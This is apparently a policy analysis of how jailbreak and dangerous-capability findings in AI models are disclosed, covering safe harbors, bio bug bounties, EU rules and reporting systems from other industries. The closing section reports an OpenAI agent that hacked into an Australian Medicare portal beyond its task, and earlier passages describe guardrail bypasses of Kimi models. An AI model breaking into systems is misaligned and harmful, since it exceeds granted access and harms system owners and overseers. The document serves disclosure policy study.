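Users of a commercial model agree to its terms of service, and a developer can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of leading companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited jailbreaks and other ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing for harmful outputs still violates developers' usage policies. Both writers have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

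The most likely penalty is losing an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing images. Starting again with a new account is hard because a company may also block the person's credit card and email address. Researchers can avoid these risks by testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

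In the United States, a developer could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. A researcher with an ordinary account would reply that the developer had authorised their access. The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) supports that argument because it held that people do not break the act merely by using information for an improper purpose if they were entitled to obtain it. But the court left open whether a written policy can make part of a system unauthorised for a user.

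Copyright law is another possible basis for a lawsuit. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A developer could argue that its model is such a work and that its filters control access to it, although a filter that blocks a dangerous answer has little to do with copyright. *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports that AI researchers petitioned for an exemption, and that the Justice Department and members of Congress wrote letters calling for legal protection for AI research. As the title suggests, the researchers did not get everything they wanted, and their next chance to petition was three years away.

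Some violations of both acts are also crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge "good-faith security research", but it defined this as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability". A researcher who got past a filter could say that they had found one, but this would be harder to say if the model had answered virology questions well and no filter had blocked them. The policy also doesn't bind companies. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

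Fear of such consequences affects what people study. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard that researchers might choose milder attacks over dangerous ones and share sensitive results only with close contacts. They acknowledge that their sample left out people who had avoided such research entirely. If biology researchers respond the same way, outsiders may be especially unlikely to test the most dangerous capabilities.

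### What a safe harbor would promise

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. One is a legal safe harbor, under which a developer would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the developer's published disclosure policy. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbid the work.

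A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's user account. The developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, have research proposals reviewed independently and promptly, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, report problems promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

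Someone who wants a weapon could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on a person's conduct, that the person might have to justify it in court, and that illegal work would never qualify. This answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a judge can spend months on what somebody did and why, but a developer has to decide quickly whether to block a user who keeps asking about pathogens.

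A proposal to have universities and nonprofits vet researchers in advance would suit biology better. Each institution would give its researchers access that the developer could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. But a skilled person without an institution would still be left out, and a developer might choose only friendly partners.

The proposal covers only released models, and a company's promise cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The protection also depends on who judges whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, and Longpre and colleagues thought this made the two companies' existing safe harbors unreliable. OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope was unclear.

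Longpre and other researchers also published a broader plan in 2025. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts as a standard report form, legal and technical safe harbors, and a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass reports to everyone affected. A shared centre would help because models with similar designs or training data often have the same flaws. Longpre told Stanford that most reports either disappear into a developer's inbox or turn into public shaming on social media.

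In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that only three accept anonymous reports and eight coordinate with other organisations. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The team then built its own form, with six required fields. It accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that may lead to an incident, so a dangerous-capability finding would qualify even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

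FLARE-AI is meant to send one report to every developer, coordinator and database concerned. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the version launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Researchers can also download the finished report and send it themselves.

### Biology bounties and their price

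OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders who find ways around their biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) opened on 17 July 2025, the day the company released ChatGPT agent. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, here a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a universal jailbreak that worked on five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme permanent and raised the reward to $50,000.

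Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI will pay nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical security flaw, more than three times the biology reward. The amounts don't necessarily reflect how dangerous OpenAI thinks each problem is, since a company also has to compete with other buyers of security flaws.

Anthropic also looks for universal jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes one round, which offered up to $25,000 to people who could defeat a safeguard system the company had not yet released. Bounties can therefore give outsiders some access before release, but Anthropic started that round with researchers from an earlier programme.

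These schemes test whether a safeguard fails, so they may not cover a finding about the model's capabilities. A researcher might notice that a model can help a beginner through a delicate laboratory step without a jailbreak. That could be more alarming than a jailbreak prompt, but it would not win OpenAI's main prize, which requires a universal jailbreak that gets answers to a fixed set of questions. A winning prompt shows that the safeguard failed, but not that the answers would help anyone in a laboratory.

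#### Confidentiality

Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign an agreement covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's programme, which bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. Neither rule, as quoted, has an end date. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. An independent researcher who enters a bounty therefore gives up the freedom to tell others, which is their main advantage over a contracted tester.

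Some secrecy is sensible, because a jailbreak published before the developer has fixed it could help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. They want researchers to be able to tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and to describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

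Anthropic already does much of this in cybersecurity. After the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards in June, it opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between these terms and the stricter ones for biology to government pressure. A better reason to be stricter about biology is that instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after a company fixes its filter. That justifies withholding the instructions, but not concealing that a safeguard failed.

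#### Researchers outside the bounties

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that aren't security vulnerabilities. But five months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone who is not accepted into a biology bounty, or will not sign its contract, has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction directly to a developer.

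Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the other large American developers even less receptive. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google says these problems need long-term work and prefers that people use the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they found no way to describe a method and no guarantee of a reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and got only an automated response, although he had included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon.

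One explanation for a developer's silence is that a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer stayed silent because of its lawyers or because its safety team was overworked. Either way, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* says many researchers never report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer.

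### Europe's promise not to retaliate

The European Code of Practice comes closer to a safe harbor than anything in US law. In Measure 3.5, Samwald and colleagues have signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. This would rule out both a lawsuit and a vindictive account ban. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

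- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law, and handle any they come across as the measure requires
- do not deliberately use their access to do anything that puts public safety or security at significant risk
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone, although an agreed disclosure timetable does not count as a threat
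- follow the developer's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when "exceptionally necessary", for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

The exception was written for cases like a biological finding. The developer could justify withholding a working prompt or the model's answers for a long time, but it would have more trouble justifying silence about the fact that an evaluator had found and reported a serious problem. The Code does not specify who decides when the developer and the evaluator disagree, and the developer controls the procedure.

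The confidentiality terms of the American bounties are hard to reconcile with this measure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but their biology bounties restrict disclosure with no published time limit. If bounty hunters count as independent external evaluators, they should normally be able to publish something after about six weeks. The companies could reply that people who enter a bounty accept its terms voluntarily, and that the bounty is separate from the access the Code requires.

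#### Who counts as an evaluator?

It is uncertain whether the promise protects someone who tests a model without an invitation. An uninvited researcher easily passes the Code's test of independence. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators whom the developer has selected. Signatories must publish criteria for choosing them and give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. (The exception for models no riskier than a reference model applies here too.)

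"The independent external evaluators" most naturally means the people the developer selected. A researcher could argue for a broader reading, because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose and lists public reporting channels and bug bounties among the ways to monitor a released model. I would not rely on that argument when deciding whether to break a developer's terms of service.

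Applying for access is safer, since a successful applicant would clearly be covered by the promise of no retaliation. They could also test the model without its safeguards, which would give them much better evidence than an ordinary user can get. But the developer chooses among the applicants, and a researcher who accepts its conditions begins to resemble a contracted tester.

#### Testing before release

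Measure 3.5 does not seem to cover pre-release testing. It is headed "Post-market monitoring" and provides access to versions of a model that is already on the market. Appendix 3.5, which covers outside evaluation before release, requires evaluators to protect confidential commercial information if they need access to it, but contains no promise about retaliation. It would be hard to infer one from the provisions' purpose, because the drafters included the promise in the post-market provisions and left it out of the pre-release ones.

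A contracted tester might get around this by applying for access under Measure 3.5 once the model is on sale, running the test again, and publishing the new results under that measure's rules. However, the developer could reject the application, and the earlier agreement could still stop the tester from revealing what it had learned before the release. Customers would also have the model before the new results were published.

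Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, make no such promise. A researcher who thinks a signatory has broken the Code could complain to the AI Office, but probably could not sue under the Code itself.

### Why biology does not fit the software model

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker or to a coordinator that can contact several makers at once. They agree to keep the flaw secret until a set date (an embargo), the makers write a fix, and the finder then publishes. The deadline gives the makers a reason to act, and users learn from the publication that they should install the update. The Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988.

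OpenAI's ordinary security bounty worked this way in a recent case. In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes how the security company Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to find a route into an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code. The researchers proved they had access without exploring sensitive material, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

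A biological capability is different because the developer may be unable to patch it. The developer can train a filter to catch a particular jailbreak, but the knowledge stays in the model, and another jailbreak may reach it. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can keep using the old version on their own computers. Fuller remedies, such as new vaccines or better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, lie outside the company and are unlikely to be ready within a 90-day embargo.

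A dangerous biological capability is also harder to prove than a software flaw. A security researcher can show that an exploit works by breaking into a test machine. Showing that a model's biological instructions work would mean following them in a laboratory, which nobody should do with a dangerous pathogen. The recipient therefore gets a less certain report and needs expert staff to judge it.

The evidence is an information hazard, because a transcript that would convince a virologist the finding is real may also help an attacker, and any copy could leak. Waiting for a fix doesn't remove this danger, since the instructions could help someone who never uses the model. A researcher can limit the number of copies, for example by sending the developer the account name and time of the conversation instead of the answers, if the developer hosts the model and keeps its logs.

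#### The Kimi disclosure

Ghosh reports in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in July 2026. The models then discussed biological weapons and suggested further ideas. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, so its evidence of failed safeguards was much stronger than its evidence of uplift.

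According to ynet's *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, Mindgard said it told Moonshot about its finding on 27 July and withheld the key details of its method when it went public about two months later. Moonshot opened an internal review and welcomed outside testing, but criticised the decision to publish.

Mindgard's approach seems reasonable. It gave Moonshot more than 30 business days, and it told readers that the safeguards were weak without explaining how to defeat them. Even so, the Kimi models have open weights, so Moonshot cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. The publication may also have prompted some people to look for the same jailbreak. The public warning was more valuable if Moonshot had been slow to act, but it is unclear from the two reports whether Moonshot had been.

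A deadline still makes sense for biology if the researcher promises to keep the prompts and answers secret indefinitely and reserves only the right to say, after an agreed period, that a problem exists and whether the developer has responded. The company would still have a reason to act, and publishing that much would give an attacker little help.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapt the software model to dangers that no single company can fix. They use "dual-use" for capabilities that pose serious risks but may also have defensive uses. Their system has three roles:

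1. A finder, such as a developer, an outside tester or an independent researcher, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability and reports it. For some finders this would be compulsory.
2. A coordinator inside the US government collects the reports and picks out the important ones.
3. Defenders investigate those reports and respond. They include government agencies, AI developers, companies that rent out computing power, and other private organisations.

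The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. A developer might add a safeguard while a health agency works on countermeasures and a computing provider tightens its security. In one of the paper's two invented examples, someone improves an open-source biological design tool so that it meaningfully helps people design pathogens. No company can switch the tool off, so the government tracks progress in the field and gradually prepares its defences.

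O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to set up clear procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers, and they want Congress to give the coordinator a legal basis for accepting reports from outside government. A researcher who doesn't know whether a finding matters could then send it to one place and let experts judge it.

The plan depends on a good definition of a dangerous capability, and the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. With a vague definition, cautious companies might send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while others might keep quiet for fear a report would fall outside the legal protections. O'Brien and colleagues say the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for child sexual abuse material, has had trouble managing its reports.

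There are further objections. A central store of the worst findings would be an obvious target for spies. Since June, developers have known that the government may respond to a finding by restricting their models, which gives them another reason to keep their own results private. And a researcher might submit a report and never learn what happened to it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose addressing that last problem with a clearinghouse run by an independent third party. It would grade jailbreaks against a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, pay a bounty, and help the researcher publish after an embargo. It would also publish statistics on how long each developer took to fix problems. This would serve the finder better, but jailbreaks are easier to fix than capabilities. A government coordinator would be better placed to handle the details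 of a biological finding, and it could publish similar statistics.

Nobody has set up the full system. The mandatory part of O'Brien and colleagues' plan was meant to build on President Biden's reporting order, which President Trump revoked seven months after they published the plan.

### Who would take a report today?

| Recipient | Can an outsider report a biological finding? | What the recipient could do |
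|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, but outside the private bounties it may not reply | Add safeguards, restrict or withdraw a hosted model |
| Other developers | Only by contacting each one, or through a member of the Frontier Model Forum | Check their own models |
| US and UK government testers | Neither appears to have a dedicated public channel | Test the model, brief other officials |
| CERT/CC | Yes, if it treats the finding as a vulnerability | Contact several developers and agree an embargo |
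| California's Office of Emergency Services | Yes, through its incident portal, but it need not read the report | Pass the report to other agencies |
| The EU's Scientific Panel | Only informally | Send the AI Office a formal alert |

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement that lets its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share information about such problems. Independent researchers are not parties to it, so a researcher who tells one member has to hope that it warns the others. If a member passed on a biological finding, several leading developers could learn of it without the researcher having to send each one a hazardous transcript. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much the members use the channel.

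Government testers have the expertise to judge a report about a biological capability, and may already have tested the model. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab could become another contact, although its announced aims do not include taking reports from outsiders. In a first message to any of these bodies, the researcher should give only the model's name, the kind of capability they found and how sure they are, and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

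CERT/CC has decades of practice dealing with several companies at once, and FLARE-AI is designed to send reports into its process. But CERT/CC specialises in computer security, so it would need help from biologists to decide whether a finding was serious.

#### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

In Europe, an outsider can report such a finding indirectly through the Scientific Panel, but cannot use the AI Office's whistleblower or complaints tools. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk.

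In its alert, the panel must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the developer. It may include information it has gathered on its own initiative, and the article doesn't prevent it from using an outsider's research. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents or evaluate the model. The Act specifically mentions evaluating a model after an alert about a concrete risk.

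Article 90 is unusually well suited to a dangerous-capability finding because an alert does not require an incident or a breach of the law. But only the panel can send an alert. An independent researcher can write to the panel's members, but they have no duty to reply, and the Act does not protect the researcher for contacting them. The researcher would also have to persuade the panel that the risk is concrete, which is difficult when the evidence is a model's answers to questions.

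### The running case with an outside finder

Suppose the contracted tester kept quiet and the developer released the model on day 30. On day 31, an independent researcher in California with an ordinary account finds that the model gives novices substantial help with the same laboratory task, even with its safeguards on.

A researcher without a contract is freer to report a finding than a contracted tester, because they have promised the developer nothing beyond its terms of service. They could contact the US testing office immediately. But they face more risk for the testing itself, which may have broken those terms. Whistleblower law is unlikely to help, since they don't work for the developer or for any company that deals with it.

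A researcher without a contract should stop testing once they have enough evidence to describe the problem, and report it to the developer on day 31 without signing anything. It would be sensible to ask the developer to confirm in writing that it regards the work as good-faith research. They could send a short notice to government testers the same day. If the developer offers them a place in its biology bounty, they should read the confidentiality terms before accepting, because the agreement might prevent them from giving further warnings.

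If the developer has signed the Code of Practice and Measure 3.5 protects this researcher, the developer could normally delay publication until about day 73. The researcher could then announce that the released model has a serious biological weakness, but still withhold the prompts and answers. With the 90-day embargo common in software, the announcement would come on day 121. Customers would be using the model during either delay unless the developer restricted it.

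The developer could close the researcher's account on day 32. The report would stand, but the researcher could no longer check whether a new filter worked. In Europe, the developer might have to update its Model Report because of the finding.

The researcher would not know that a professional biosecurity organisation had reached the same result a month earlier with the safeguards off. The two findings would be much harder to dismiss together. The developer has seen both, but it disputes the organisation's finding and has no duty to tell the researcher about it. A coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues propose could have connected the two findings if the organisation had been free to report.

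## Do duties or protected channels bring more dangers to light?

Older industries use both legal duties and protected channels, and get different information from each. Duties work best for events that a company cannot easily hide or redefine, such as a plane crash. Protected channels can produce far more reports of near misses, but only where people trust the channel. No study appears to have compared the two routes for the same danger, and nobody has tried either on a large scale for findings about AI models. The evidence comes from other industries and from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI had to decide for itself when to tell a government that one of the company's agents had broken into an official website.

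### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They read the literature on each industry and sorted its reporting systems by seven features:

- the goal, which is either to learn from mistakes or to hold someone responsible
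- who reports, and to whom
- whether reports concern safety, security or people's rights
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether the reporter is named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with the report

This method shows how established systems are usually built, but it cannot prove that any feature made them succeed, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust systems and had no comparison group. Their paper also leaves out whistleblowing, so it covers only some of the protected channels.

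In Wei and Heim's terms, a dangerous-capability finding is a hazard. Reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation appear to accept reports of hazards as well as incidents. Wei and Heim add that some AI hazards may be visible only to experts such as red-teamers, who might need a separate channel from ordinary users.

Compulsory reporting mostly covers severe harm, and it does produce reports. One analysis estimates that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, because the law requires them to. Kesari (2023) found that making companies report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. This is better evidence than a count of reports because it suggests that companies became more careful.

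Companies also exploit loose wording. Some states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and Kesari found that companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. The US road safety regulator had not made clear which defect documents car manufacturers must hand over. Manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that the problems concerned safety, although one later recalled its vehicles over them. A phrase such as "material uplift" would give an AI developer at least as much room to argue.

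A duty to report only serious harm also misses most of the incidents an industry could learn from. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim therefore see a role for voluntary channels alongside compulsory ones. Legal protection seems to help. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though some might not have followed through.

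Few reporting systems manage to support both learning and punishment, because someone who expects a fine is unlikely to voluntarily report their own mistake. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

### Four systems and what they would do with a finding

#### Aviation

US aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain serious incidents. The board investigates but cannot fine anyone. A crash is hard to conceal, so compliance depends little on the operator's honesty.

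Near misses are much easier to keep quiet, so aviation has a confidential channel for them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes their names. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not fine a person or suspend their licence over a violation they reported within ten days. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or people with a recent record of violations, and the FAA may still find that a violation occurred.

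According to Wei and Heim, NASA has received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and learned of hazards that no other source had revealed. The total is weak evidence of how many accidents the reporting system prevented. Counting reports about AI would raise a similar problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that one cannot tell from simple counts whether a system is more harmful than another or only more widely used.

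The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also had NASA run its version. Only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted recipient was therefore not enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and already share little.

Immunity from the regulator would also help a scientist who reports a biological finding less than it helps a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace, because the scientist has broken no rule and is afraid of an employer or client instead. Confidentiality would be weaker because few people know a test result on an unreleased model, so the scientist would be easier to identify than one of the many thousands of pilots who could have filed a report with NASA.

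Separating the office that receives reports from the regulator would be useful for AI, since the US testing office belongs to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June. But an office that could neither act nor quickly alert someone who could would be of little help days before a release.

#### Nuclear suppliers

US nuclear law comes closer to requiring reports of findings. The regulation 10 CFR Part 21 requires companies that build, operate or supply nuclear plants to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if the defective part has not failed.

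A company that finds a part deviating from its specification has 60 days to evaluate whether the deviation could create such a hazard, or to send an interim report if it needs longer. If it could, staff must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days. That officer then has two days to notify the commission and 30 days to follow up in writing. Directors and officers who knowingly fail to do so can personally face civil penalties.

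The commission's own inspector general found in a 2011 audit, *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21*, that staff at more than a quarter of operating nuclear plants did not normally report defects under Part 21 unless the separate rules on events also required a report. The regulations and guidance were confusing, and the commission had not fined a plant operator for failing to report a defect in at least eight years. Even in a heavily inspected industry, the duty did not get some plants to routinely report defects that fell outside the event rules.

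An AI version would also lack a fixed standard. Engineers can compare a valve with its specification, but nobody has written a specification that limits what a general-purpose model should know about virology. The developer's own safety framework could serve as one, but the developer can rewrite it.

Part 21 also generally applies to parts that a supplier has delivered. A supplier that finds a cracked valve in its own warehouse can remove the danger by scrapping it. But if a developer quietly delays a model that helps novices make pathogens, other developers may still release one with the same capability within weeks. The authorities therefore have a reason to hear about a finding even if the developer deals with it responsibly.

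A nuclear supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation must inform its affected customers within five working days so that they can evaluate it. This provision would transfer well to AI, where a similar rule could require a developer without biologists to give a worrying result to someone competent to judge it.

#### Company auditors

Section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act deals with the situation in which a client disagrees with an outside examiner. Congress added it in 1995 for the auditors of public companies. It works in stages:

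1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether one probably occurred, and make sure that management and the audit committee know about it unless it is clearly inconsequential.
2. If the act materially affects the accounts, senior management has not put things right, and this is serious enough to affect the audit report or make the auditor resign, the auditor must report to the full board.
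3. The board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of its notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC its own report. Resigning does not remove this duty.

The auditor cannot face a private lawsuit over what it says in that report.

The SEC has received few of these reports. The Government Accountability Office counted 29 between the start of 1996 and May 2003, in *Securities Exchange Act: Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, although the SEC oversaw thousands of companies. The threat may work, with managers usually correcting the problem before it reaches the board. Auditors may also avoid the conclusion that would oblige them to report a client. The period includes the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so the second explanation deserves some weight.

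Section 10A's stages would suit a contracted tester because they give the developer a chance to respond first, then stop it from hiding the result by refusing to respond. But American AI developers could avoid a similar duty by not using outside testers, whereas public companies must have their accounts audited. An illegal act is also easier to define than a dangerous capability, because a law already describes it.

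#### Exploited software flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

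It is too early to judge the duty's results. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. Under the act's recitals, manufacturers do not have to report flaws found through good-faith testing, although anyone may report them voluntarily. EU legislators therefore considered such findings and chose to leave them out of the duty.

In 2023, more than 50 security experts objected to a draft of the reporting rule, warning that a government collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and tempt intelligence agencies to use it. The final act lets authorities delay passing on a report for security reasons. A collection of biological findings would need stricter limits, because developers may never be able to fix the problems found.

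#### The running case under borrowed rules

Suppose a government copied each of these rules for AI and replaced "defect" or "illegal act" with "dangerous capability" where necessary.

| Rule copied from | When would the authority hear about the day-0 result? |
|---|---|
| Aviation, accident reports | Only after an accident |
| Aviation, confidential reports | On day 0, if the tester's scientist chose to report |
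| Nuclear suppliers | Between about day 60 and day 70, if the developer used all the time allowed |
| Company auditors | Within two business days of the tester taking the dispute to the developer's board |
| Exploited software flaws | Within 24 hours of the developer learning that someone had misused the model |

The auditors' rule suits this case best because the result goes to the authority if the developer refuses to act. Under the nuclear rule, a developer that doubted the result could keep evaluating it until after the release.

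### Who exposes wrongdoing

Research on corporate fraud shows that those with a formal duty to find it leave much of it for others to expose. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light. Among the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Auditors and the SEC, which have the clearest legal responsibility for finding fraud, together exposed the same share as employees.

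Dyck and colleagues think that access to information explains much of this. An employee may discover a fraud during ordinary work, while an outsider has to go looking for it. Money matters too. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can keep a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities because they had exposed fraud.

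The study could include only frauds that somebody exposed. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same three economists estimate that about two-thirds of frauds go undetected. The percentages therefore cover only who finds the frauds that come out, and exposing the others may have required different people.

The finding about access should apply to AI, because few people can test a model before its release. The media and industry regulators would probably play a smaller part than they did in fraud cases, because fraud leaves traces in accounts, prices and unpaid bills, while outsiders would learn about an unreleased model's dangers only if someone told them.

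Whistleblower rewards would be harder to copy. The government can pay a healthcare whistleblower out of the money it recovers from the fraudster, but a dangerous-capability finding may involve no violation, and so no money to recover. Rewards for employees who report such findings would then have to come from public funds or a levy on developers. The government would also need rules to stop people from claiming a reward for every ambiguous test score.

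### The Medicare portal and voluntary notice

Before Australia began planning a reporting law, companies decided for themselves whether to tell its government about a breach by their own AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament in October 2026 and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. By then, OpenAI had been slow to give such notice voluntarily.

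Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health body. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

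| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies had been told | 92 |

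The breach was a fairly small incident rather than a finding. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describing the impact as "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still complained about the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

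OpenAI deserves some credit for that reason. It found the breach by reviewing billions of agent runs and reported it to a government that knew nothing about it. But it began the review after the Hugging Face breach made headlines, so the case shows what a company discloses voluntarily under intense public attention. A developer with a disputed test result and no victim would feel less pressure to tell anyone.

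A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, and a duty that starts when the company learns of a breach would not have changed that. OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to send the email. If a reporting duty had covered the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have expired by 15 August and a 15-day deadline by 27 August.

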